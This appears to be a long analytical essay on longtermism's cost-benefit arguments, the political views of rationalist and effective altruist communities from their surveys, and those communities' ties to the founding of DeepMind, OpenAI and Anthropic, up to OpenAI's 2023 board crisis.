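Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it brings *v* for the century itself, plus the expected value of all later centuries:

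v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

To get the gain, multiply the extra chance of survival by what survival is worth:

fr × v/r = fv

The *r* has cancelled out. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but the people saved are likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects exactly balance. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Eliminating it is worth one century, which is an enormous good but far less than Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives.

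Defenders of longtermism might say that later centuries will be better or more crowded. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times this one, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* becomes *fv*/*r*, where *v* is this century's value and *r* is the risk per century. At a 20% risk, a cut of a tenth is then worth half of this century's value. Lowering the risk in every century doesn't help much either. If all centuries are equally valuable, permanently cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of one century's value.

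What rescues the argument is a drop in risk. Ord and others think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when it is strong enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so. If it gets through, it may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad works out what cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth, in centuries of human life, if the risk is 20% during the perilous period:

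| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and humanity is almost completely safe afterwards. Thorstad doubts both conditions. He argues that if new technology makes this century dangerous, more powerful technology should make later centuries worse. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but Thorstad points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Uniting the world under one state would multiply the number of people those governments care about by at most twenty, and risk would have to fall by much more than that for the argument to work. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people grow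 richer, they will care less about consuming more and spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from technology rather than consumption, and that technology meant for safety can also be dangerous. For example, a machine for deflecting asteroids could also aim one at Earth.

Thorstad sets aside the most common answer among people who worry about AI, that AI itself will end the peril. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, distinguishes ongoing dangers, such as asteroids, from dangers that come with a single transition. Superintelligence may kill everyone when it arrives, but if it doesn't, the danger from it may be over, and a well-behaved superintelligence could guard against other dangers. If the peril ends within this century and the risk afterward is 0.01%, Thorstad's formula puts the gain at 200 centuries.

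This reply is coherent, but it makes AI both the main danger and the main reason to expect safety. People who expect a hard takeoff, with one machine soon in charge of everything, will find this natural, but those who expect many AI systems to compete over many decades have much less reason to think the danger will ever end.

### Other objections

In 2012, Karnofsky's supporters and critics kept returning to a thought experiment that Yudkowsky had named Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use magic to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless you give him five dollars. You don't believe him, but if the number is large enough, paying has a higher expected value than keeping the money. Many of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leaders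 did too. They thought disaster was likely, and even a 10% chance of catastrophe would be far higher than the chance that the mugger is telling the truth.

That answers the objection as it applies to the size of the risk, but a single donor's effect on it is still tiny. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that donating $1,000 lowers the risk by one in 100 billion. Voters and people who wear seat belts also act on small probabilities, though they have much better evidence for those probabilities.

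Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a vast good can outweigh any certain good. It is hard to avoid. Suppose you have a chance of winning a prize, and can swap it for a 0.1% lower chance of winning one a billion times as good. The swap looks good, but after 20,000 such swaps you would have almost no chance of winning anything. Nick Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory must approve the whole series, refuse one of the swaps, or rank the options inconsistently. Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the weakest points of their case. Effective altruists are divided as well. In the 2024 survey, respondents somewhat agreed that they were comfortable supporting long shots, but on average they were neutral about ignoring risk altogether.

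Greaves and MacAskill also worry about cluelessness, the problem that nobody can foresee most of an act's consequences. Saving a child's life affects who marries whom, and therefore which people exist in 300 years, and one of those people might be a tyrant. This is a problem for every consequentialist, including those who buy malaria nets. Longtermists reply that extinction is special because its effects don't fade or cancel out. But that explains only why extinction matters, not which acts prevent it. Karnofsky had suspected that the institute was making disaster more likely, and some of the people who took its warnings most seriously went on to found AI companies. Longtermists must be able to answer questions like whether this made the world safer, and nobody has a reliable way to do so.

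Others reject the idea that an empty universe is a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. On this attractive view, nobody misses out by never being born, so nearly all of Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives no longer count. But almost everyone thinks it wrong to create a child whose life will be nothing but agony, and it is hard to explain why that child's suffering counts against creating it if a happy child's joy doesn't count in favour. Utilitarians who count everyone face a different problem, because their view implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. People who have studied these questions for decades still disagree, so it seems unwise to let a charity's whole budget depend on one answer.

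A simpler complaint is that longtermists neglect people who are suffering now. Singer, whose essay had helped to start the movement, warned in 2021 that viewing the world's problems in terms of extinction can make them seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything. Critics who use the term TESCREAL, an acronym for longtermism, transhumanism and five related outlooks, have taken this criticism much further. Greaves and MacAskill's condition about rights is meant to rule out atrocities, but it doesn't answer the complaint about neglect. A billion dollars spent on AI safety could instead have bought bed nets for children and saved about 180,000 lives, at $5,500 each.

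### The case from people now alive

Many people who work on AI risk think that arguments about future generations matter little, because they expect the catastrophe within their own lifetimes. If AI may soon kill everyone, the lives of the roughly eight billion people alive today are reason enough to act. Bostrom had touched on the idea in 2003. Gregory Lewis tried to estimate the value of reducing existential risk for existing people in 2018, and Carl Shulman argued in 2021 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on it. In 2022 Scott Alexander wrote that longtermism and worry about extinction seldom lead to different actions, and that most people will listen more readily to a warning that they and everyone they know might die.

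Whether the argument works depends on the probability. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, but includes only the eight billion people alive today.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |

If the risk is 0.1%, nets at $5,500 a life are the better choice, and a donor would have to care about future generations to prefer AI safety. At Ord's estimate of 10%, AI safety is more than forty times as cost-effective as nets, even counting only people alive today. The gap narrows a little because children saved by nets have more years left than the average adult. The comparison depends just as much on the guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes, which has even less evidence behind it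 than the risk estimates.

Governments can justify spending money to reduce the risk at much lower probabilities than charities can. American regulators value preventing one death at around $10 million. Lowering the risk by one in 100,000 would prevent about 3,300 expected deaths among Americans alone, worth $33 billion, so spending $1 billion would be justified even at the lowest probability in the table.

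It is hard to tell how many effective altruists hold this view. A reader of the 2024 survey asked why anyone still classed AI as a longtermist cause when so many expected trouble within ten years. The survey team answered that respondents who rated AI highly were more likely to say the very long-term future mattered most, and allocated more of the movement's resources to longtermist causes. Their allocations are weak evidence of longtermism, because the survey's label for those causes included global catastrophic risks, and someone afraid for her own children would have chosen it too.

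Thorstad's argument concerns the value of later centuries, so it loses its force if only living people count. Extinction is then no longer a special case, because a disaster that kills 99% of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone. For a longtermist, losing the last 1% would be worse than losing the other 99%, because those survivors could rebuild.

The biggest change is in how long a delay is worth accepting for the sake of safety. Bostrom pointed out that people alive today might benefit enormously from advanced technology, perhaps by living far longer, but only if it arrives before they die. Around 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could have saved them all, a year's delay means 60 million more deaths, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives. On those figures, that reduction in risk would justify a delay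 of about 16 months, compared with ten million years on Bostrom's utilitarian calculation. People who don't expect AI to cure ageing can accept a much longer delay than 16 months, because they expect to miss only the ordinary benefits of new technology while they wait.

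## Political views of the communities, from 2007 to the 2024 surveys

For years, rationalists avoided arguing about elections, though they readily calculated how many lives might be lost to a delay in AI. The habit goes back to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. He argued that people who weigh evidence calmly at work stop doing so when a question is tied to a political party. They treat arguments as soldiers, backing every argument for their side and attacking every argument against it, and conceding a point feels like treason. He traced this to the small groups in which humans evolved, where ending up on the wrong side of an argument could get you killed. This evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the behaviour itself is easy to observe.

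He therefore advised people who teach reasoning not to take their examples from current politics, and to use Louis XVI if they needed a political one. He complained about a standard problem in AI research in which Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and the question is whether Nixon is a pacifist. He thought it would mainly distract students and annoy the Republicans among them. He had no objection to someone writing about attempts to ban evolution from schools, as long as they didn't blame the whole Republican Party. He wasn't asking anyone to be apolitical, or even neutral, and he thought people should apply their own reasoning to politics, but he considered it a terrible subject for learning to reason.

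### From advice to norm

Readers went much further than the essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* did. In the July 2012 LessWrong thread *Is Politics the Mindkiller*, one member complained that people voted down any comment that looked remotely political. Another pointed out that this was a custom among users, not a rule made by moderators. A January 2012 post, *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, had already objected that members were using the essay as a ban on discussing politics. One commenter on that post thought that treating arguments as soldiers was practically the definition of democracy.

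The July thread was meant to test the norm. A user called OrphanWilde started it as a place for political argument, and asked people to make one argument per comment and to vote for whatever they found convincing, whichever side it helped. OrphanWilde began with an argument against abortion, despite not being opposed to it. Members then debated organ sales, the death penalty, free markets and fraternity hazing. One reader said they had learned as much about organ donation from ten minutes of the thread as they would from a two-hour argument in ordinary life.

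OrphanWilde called the test inconclusive, which is fair because everyone knew they were taking part in a test and there was no comparison thread. The main lessons were that members disliked being told how to vote, and that the debate spilled into the rest of the site because LessWrong showed new comments from every thread in one list.

In a 2013 study, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of numbers and asked what it showed. People who were good with numbers usually got it right when the table was about a skin cream. But when the same numbers were about gun control, people often misread results that went against their politics, and those who were good with numbers were the most divided. Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. If the finding holds, it counts against the hope that a community can overcome partisanship through statistical skill.

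LessWrong's moderators later kept many divisive posts off the front page, leaving them on their authors' personal blogs. The taboo has since weakened. Posts that link to Yudkowsky's essay include a conservative case for AI alignment (2024), a proposal for a political coalition built on honesty (2025) and an account of what people in Washington say about advanced AI (2026).

### The libertarian inheritance

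The mailing lists where Yudkowsky started out were full of libertarians, and in Cato Unbound's *True Rejection* (2011) he still called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian". He wrote that he wouldn't be a libertarian in a world where policies usually achieved their stated aims and people grew happier as governments did more. But he believed that about 90% of bright ideas for government action go wrong somehow, and that most of the time they do more harm than good. This commitment is much weaker than the belief that taxation is theft, because evidence about particular policies can overturn it.

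Some members found the sympathy for markets odd. One of them argued in the 2012 thread that a free market resembles evolution, a blind process that finds workable solutions regardless of who suffers. Rationalists wanted to replace evolution's work with deliberate engineering, for instance by curing ageing, and the member asked why they shouldn't do the same for the economy. A critic of economic planning replied that nobody knows enough to engineer an economy, and that officials have aims of their own. The first member answered that doctors don't fully understand the body either, but vaccines work, and so does European public healthcare.

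In 2000 Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a more radical answer to bad government, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define national welfare, perhaps as an index of income, health and leisure, and betting markets would determine the policies.

Suppose someone proposes a carbon tax. In two separate markets, traders buy and sell an asset that will pay one dollar for every point on the index in ten years. The first market cancels all its trades if the tax fails, and the second does so if the tax passes. If the asset costs $62 in the first market and $60 in the second, traders expect the country to do better with the tax, so it becomes law.

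These prices can mislead. If governments build space telescopes only in boom years, the market's forecast of welfare with a new telescope will be high even if telescopes do nothing for welfare. Hanson thinks this problem is small when the prices determine the decision and nobody in charge knows more than the traders. A rich trader might also try to get a law passed by pushing up a price. In 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter set up a laboratory market in which some traders had a reason to push prices up. The other traders allowed for this, and prices stayed about as accurate as without it, though the stakes were tiny compared with a national law. The hardest problem is probably the index, because anything the representatives can't measure, or forget to include, won't affect which laws pass.

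Hanson also helped design the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon project for betting on events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it in July 2003 as gambling on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Few people want to be governed by markets, even among rationalists. In *2014 Survey Results*, 41 people (2.7%) chose "futarchist" from a long list of political labels. Using betting markets to make forecasts has been far more popular.

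### Thiel and the neoreactionaries

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the Singularity Institute more than $1 million in its early years. In 2009 he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. His donations, which critics often cite, are weak evidence of the institute's politics because hardly anyone else would fund work on superintelligence at the time. Thiel has long worried that technology is advancing too slowly, and he turned against the institute's circle as its warnings grew more pessimistic. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he described the Antichrist as someone who wants to stop science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

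Thiel's venture fund also backed a company founded by Curtis Yarvin, the best-known neoreactionary. Neoreactionaries think democracy has failed and want a king or a figure like a chief executive to rule instead. Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias in its early days under the name Mencius Moldbug, and debated futarchy with Hanson in person in 2010. Michael Anissimov, who had been the Singularity Institute's media director, also became a neoreactionary.

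Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's leading writers, both rejected neoreaction. In March 2013 Alexander set out the movement's ideas as persuasively as he could, and in October he published a long rebuttal in which he checked its claims about crime, war and the stability of monarchies against the historical record. Yudkowsky publicly denied any connection between neoreaction and LessWrong.

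Alexander returned to the subject in September 2014 in the essay "I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup". He sorted Americans into tribes more by culture than by how they voted: a conservative Red Tribe, a liberal Blue Tribe and, half in jest, a Grey Tribe of libertarian atheists who read blogs, take Ubers and get upset about the war on drugs. He mainly argued that people reserve their hatred for neighbours who differ from them slightly. He noticed that he had enjoyed criticising the Blue Tribe, and took this as a sign that he didn't really belong to it.

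The essay also drew on a recent LessWrong census. When "libertarian" was an option, only 4% of respondents called themselves conservative, including 3% who were neoreactionaries. A right-winger on LessWrong was therefore probably a very unusual one, which may explain some of the site's reputation. In 2014, 29 of 1,503 respondents (1.9%) chose the neoreactionary label. In the censuses from 2022 to 2024, between 1% and 2% called themselves reactionary.

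A small group can still have influence beyond its numbers when its arguments receive long and serious replies, and critics can reasonably object to that attention. In 2024 some effective altruists complained that Manifest, a forecasting conference at Lighthaven, had hosted Richard Hanania, a writer who had published racist articles under a pseudonym and later disowned them.

### Party and ideology in the surveys

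In every LessWrong census below, most respondents or very nearly half chose a left-of-centre label, and at least a quarter were libertarians.

| Political label | 2011 | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | 1,090 | 1,503 | 165 | 493 | 258 |
| Liberal | 34.5% | 27.7% | 27.3% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Libertarian | 32.3% | 25.2% | 33.9% | 25.2% | 27.5% |
| Social democratic | not offered | 38.9% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 17.8% |
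| Socialist | 26.6% | not offered | 6.7% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Conservative | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

Much of the change between years comes from changes to the questionnaire. In 2014 the organisers renamed "socialist" as "social democratic" but kept the same description, and about eight percentage points of liberals switched to it. Later censuses offered both labels and added others, such as "green". The label "liberal" is also ambiguous. Several people in 2024 wrote in "classical liberal", which usually means someone who favours free markets.

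Libertarians led liberals by 11 people in *2022 Survey Results*. The organiser later blamed a write-in option for drawing votes away from the liberals, but only ten people chose "other", so libertarians would still have led by one if all ten had been liberals. Even in a random sample of 165 people, a figure like 33.9% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. The census therefore does not support the claim that rationalists moved right in 2022 and left again in 2023.

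Effective altruists are further left and much less libertarian. The closest American comparison is a question YouGov asked adult citizens in November and December 2024, in its *Political Viewpoint*.

| | EA Survey 2024 | US adult citizens, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | 3,288 |
| Left or centre-left | 70% | 26% |
| Centre | 11.9% | 24% |
| Right or centre-right | 4.5% | 34% |
| Libertarian | 7.3% | not offered |
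| Not sure | no figure | 15% |

Age and income don't explain the gap, since only 28% of Americans under 30 and 31% of those with family incomes above $100,000 placed themselves left of centre. But the comparison is loose, because about two-thirds of EA respondents lived outside the United States and "left" means different things in different countries. Pew Research Center's *The 2026 Pew Research Political Typology* (2026) sorts Americans into nine groups instead of placing them on a left-right scale. In November 2025, 48% fell into the four groups with "left", "liberal" or "progressive" in their names, and 44% into the four on the right.

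Between 2022 and 2024, the share of EA respondents who called themselves left rather than centre-left fell, while the centre-left and centre grew. One reader suspected that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals, so the survey team tracked the people it could identify in both years. Of 228 who were on the left in 2022, 61 had moved to the centre-left by 2024. Left-wing respondents were about as likely to drop out of the sample as centrists, and right-wing respondents were somewhat more likely to. Some people had therefore moved towards the centre, although the team could track only about a quarter of the 2022 respondents.

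The larger survey of Astral Codex Ten readers had similar results. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that in 2025, 65% of readers were affiliated with the Democrats and 10% with the Republicans, compared with 28% and 26% in a national survey. The author warns that an AI wrote much of the analysis, and that the national survey counted far more people as independents. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 7.4% of readers viewed Donald Trump favourably, up from 4.3% a year earlier.

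Few members of these communities identify with the right at all, which counts against calling them a front for the far right. But about a quarter of LessWrong's respondents are libertarians, and about a quarter of effective altruists place themselves in the centre, on the right or with the libertarians, so the communities aren't uniformly left-wing either. Because the samples are self-selected, the figures can't show what founders, funders or staff in Berkeley believe.

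When Alexander surveyed his readers, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less for someone caught ten times. His comment section had given him the impression that his readers wanted very harsh punishments for crime.

Political labels also give an incomplete picture of respondents' views. On scales from 1 to 5, respondents to the 2022 census averaged 4.2 towards the pro-choice side on abortion, 4.1 towards open immigration and 3.7 in favour of a basic income, but they leaned slightly towards lower taxes (2.7) and a lower minimum wage (2.8). No large American party offers that combination. Respondents were also nearly neutral, at 2.9, on "human biodiversity", a term that mostly refers to claims about inherited differences between races. Most liberals elsewhere would probably be far more hostile to it, so there is some evidence for critics' view that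 the community is too relaxed about such claims, though it comes from only 153 people.

### Favourite causes outside AI

Many members of both communities want cities to allow more housing. When a city blocks new homes, rents rise and some people who would have moved there for better jobs stay away. Open Philanthropy started funding campaigns for new housing in 2015, when few other foundations did. Supporters often cited a 2019 estimate by the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti that restrictions on building had cut American growth by more than a third between 1964 and 2009. The economist Brian Greaney has since argued that calculation errors greatly inflated the estimate. Cheaper rent is a good enough reason to build, but a cause given high priority because of one very large estimate can lose that priority if the estimate is wrong.

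The argument for immigration also starts from a very large estimated benefit. In 2011 the economist Michael Clemens reviewed estimates that removing all barriers to migration would raise world output by 50% to 150%, mainly because the same worker produces far more in a rich country. Nobody has tried this, and the estimates depend on rich countries continuing to work as well as they do now. One member argued in the 2012 thread that governments will compete to serve people well only if people can move freely. Another replied that landlords compete for tenants and still choose whom to let in.

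Many members want governments to guard against pandemics by stockpiling protective equipment, watching for new viruses and tightening the rules for risky laboratory work. They also want drugs and vaccines to reach people sooner. In 2020 effective altruists helped launch 1Day Sooner, which recruited volunteers for trials that deliberately infect vaccinated people. These trials can produce results faster than ordinary vaccine trials, which have to wait for enough people to catch the disease by chance.

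The complaint about drug regulators is that the public blames them for approving a dangerous drug but seldom for delaying a good one. Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and extra tests would take two years. If there is a 10% chance that the drug is dangerous, the delay would lead to 18,000 deaths on average. The tests would save lives overall only if a dangerous drug would kill more than 180,000 people before anyone noticed. But this calculation assumes that any drug that isn't dangerous works, and trials exist largely to find that out. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. Alexander has criticised American regulators for being too slow with an infant nutrition product and for approving an Alzheimer's drug on poor evidence.

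Animal welfare is a bigger cause among effective altruists than among rationalists. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and neither major American party campaigns on how those animals live. Since 2016 Open Philanthropy has funded campaigns that press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Part of the appeal of these campaigns is that they work without anyone having to win an election.

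### Ranking issues by size and neglect

These causes have little in common except how people chose them. Members first apply the effective altruists' test of scale and neglectedness, and ask much later, if at all, which party a cause would help. In a 2007 post, Hanson compared politics to a tug-of-war in which most people join one of the two teams. He argued that someone who wants to move the rope should pull it sideways, because few people will resist.

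Ranking causes this way means comparing things that many people think nobody should compare. In *True Rejection*, Yudkowsky described research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock about a hospital administrator who must choose whether to spend a million dollars on a kidney for one child or on equipment and salaries. Most liberals and conservatives wanted to punish the administrator just for thinking about the choice, but libertarians did not. Yudkowsky took this as a clue to what makes people libertarian, but it may be a better clue to what rationalists and effective altruists share, including those who vote for social democrats.

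Kidney donation has been a typical cause. Members argued about organ sales in the 2012 thread, where one thought the objections far too weak to justify so many deaths, and another feared that families would pressure poor relatives into selling. Alexander gave a kidney to a stranger in 2023 and endorsed a proposal to give such donors a $50,000 tax credit, spread over five years to deter people who are desperate for cash.

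The method is easy to misuse. A user in the 2012 thread who wanted quicker and cheaper executions compared the money this would save with the lives it could save in Africa, at an implied $500 per life. One reader replied that GiveWell's figures at the time were about $1,600 to $4,000. Another objected, more convincingly, that the comparison was irrelevant because no government would spend the savings on malaria nets. The user's argument could also be made against road repairs or almost anything else a rich country pays for.

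People who look for neglected issues can also overlook a more important one that already gets plenty of attention. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the American aid agency, and ended most of its programmes, including many against malaria and HIV. Private donors could replace only a fraction of the money. Partisan politics had affected the effective altruists' oldest cause more than most of their own grants could. That August, a post on the EA Forum called politics a blind spot of the movement.

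A LessWrong post from 2012 argued that voting is like giving thousands of dollars to charity. An American voter has roughly a one in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $1,000 better off, the vote is worth $300 billion divided by 60 million, or $5,000. But the voter has to know which candidate is better, and partisans are usually the most confident that they do.

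## From warning about AI to founding AI companies, 2014–2023

Before 2020, few rationalists or effective altruists tried to influence AI through elections. Some of those who most feared superintelligence sought more direct influence by helping to found, fund or staff the companies building it.

### Why build what you fear

The argument goes back to Yudkowsky, whose institute planned to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. In the 2010s researchers began getting striking results from neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and people with far more money took up similar reasoning:

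1. Advanced AI is coming whatever any one group does, because it is too useful for every company and government to leave alone.
2. The developers in the lead decide how much testing to do and when to stop, so it's better if they take the danger seriously.
3. Safety research needs the most capable systems, because a method that controls a weak model may fail on a strong one.
4. A leading company can set norms. If it adopts safety rules and customers or officials like them, its rivals have to match them.

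The Economist reported in 2025 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks rivals feel compelled to follow the company's example. He calls this effect a "race to the top".

The case for founding an AI company depends almost entirely on the claim that AI is coming anyway. If staying out would delay superintelligence by a decade, a careful person should probably stay out and use the decade to work on alignment.

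Other members of the same communities argued early on that each new company speeds up the race, because it hires engineers, attracts investors and shows its rivals what is possible. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a contest in which each team could go faster by skimping on safety. They found that adding teams can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, the danger also grew when the teams knew more about each other's progress.

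Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, but an example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments can be weighed against each other. Suppose a careless developer who finishes first has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful one has a 10% chance, and careful developers have a 20% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%, or 26%. If a new careful company raises the chance of a careful winner to 50%, the risk falls to 20%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and hurrying multiplies both developers' risks by more than 1.3, the new company has increased the overall risk.

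### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010 and met Peter Thiel there, reportedly through Yudkowsky. Thiel's fund and Jaan Tallinn became early investors. The founders got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in January 2014, but Google never published the members' names.

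The sale alarmed Elon Musk, who had also invested. In 2014 he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they announced OpenAI, a nonprofit, with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others.

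OpenAI's founders at first proposed to spread AI widely so that no one could monopolise it. Within days, Scott Alexander objected in an essay that in a hard takeoff, where AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, this would help careless developers as much as careful ones. Someone sent Musk the essay, and Sutskever answered in a private email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. The founders had accepted part of the rationalists' argument about how fast AI could advance, but the public still knew OpenAI mainly for its openness.

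They also disagreed about who could be trusted with control. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman testified that they had started the company partly because no one person should control such a technology. He recalled that his co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if Musk controlled it and died, and that Musk suggested control might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Altman was testifying in his own defence, but Sutskever also told the court that Musk's push for a controlling stake had felt aggressive.

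Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In its charter that year, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building advanced AI first, and to start helping it. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to the few organisations outside universities and governments that were advancing AI and employing the best researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence events far more than any group that worked only on safety. Karnofsky planned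 to visit about once a week and encourage work on alignment and policy.

The foundation also disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could therefore give the foundation's judgement less weight, but the conflict of interest remained.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI was gaining something other than money, namely the endorsement of the main funder of AI safety. That seems right, since OpenAI already had wealthy backers and would have existed without the grant. But the grant was still more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI later said it had received in total donations.

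It is hard to say what the seat achieved, because Karnofsky's work on the board was confidential and Open Philanthropy never published a detailed account of its effects. He left the board in 2021, by which time his wife was starting a rival company.

### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They described the company as a bet on safety research by a small group who trusted each other. In 2022 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had to build models close to the best available to study their dangers, but shouldn't race ahead of other companies or stir up excitement about giant models.

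There was also a fight over who ran OpenAI. Sutskever later wrote in a memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman would neither accept nor refuse. In October 2025, Sutskever said under oath that he thought Amodei's conditions were unfair but admitted that he didn't know exactly what they were, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. There could easily have been both a disagreement about safety and a struggle for control.

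Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, led a $580 million round the following April. Three of effective altruism's largest donors had invested in a company that would compete with one Open Philanthropy had supported. Tallinn was glad that a safety-focused company existed, but he also called it proliferation.

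### Ties to effective altruism, and denials

Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Karnofsky, his former housemate, married Daniela Amodei in 2017 and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Amanda Askell, an early employee, was once married to William MacAskill. In early 2025 the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell.

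Staff have kept moving from effective altruist organizations to AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes almost seven years on the team that studied how soon advanced AI would come, how fast it would take off and how dangerous it would be. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Anthropic's leaders say they don't belong to the effective altruism movement. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in its early days who now distances himself from it and says he isn't part of it. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. She has compared her position to sharing some views with a political ideology without belonging to a party.

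Many effective altruists found her remarks to *Wired* evasive. On their wedding website in 2017, she and Karnofsky had written that they were both excited about effective altruism. Her own statement is better evidence of her views than the marriage, but it doesn't show what she believed eight years later. People often share a movement's aims but dislike its label, especially after a scandal. The ties do show where Anthropic found much of its early money and staff. One employee who identifies as an effective altruist has said the company is vastly closer to the movement than almost any other large firm, but vastly less close than an actual EA organisation.

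Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever donated. If much of that goes to effective altruist causes, the charities that receive it will have a reason to criticize Anthropic less. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has already grown too close to the industry. The pledges also make it easy for Anthropic's critics to dismiss effective altruists' criticism of its rivals, whether or not it is fair.

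### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to fire the chief executive, and its independent members held no shares. After several departures, the board had six directors by autumn 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of a British effective altruist charity. Neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, had known ties to the movement.

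On 17 November those four directors removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made the directors' job harder. The directors gave no examples. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

Many people blamed effective altruism at once. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried two weeks earlier, and Roberts (2023) quoted a critic who wondered whether the firing was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup". ("Decel" is an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down.)

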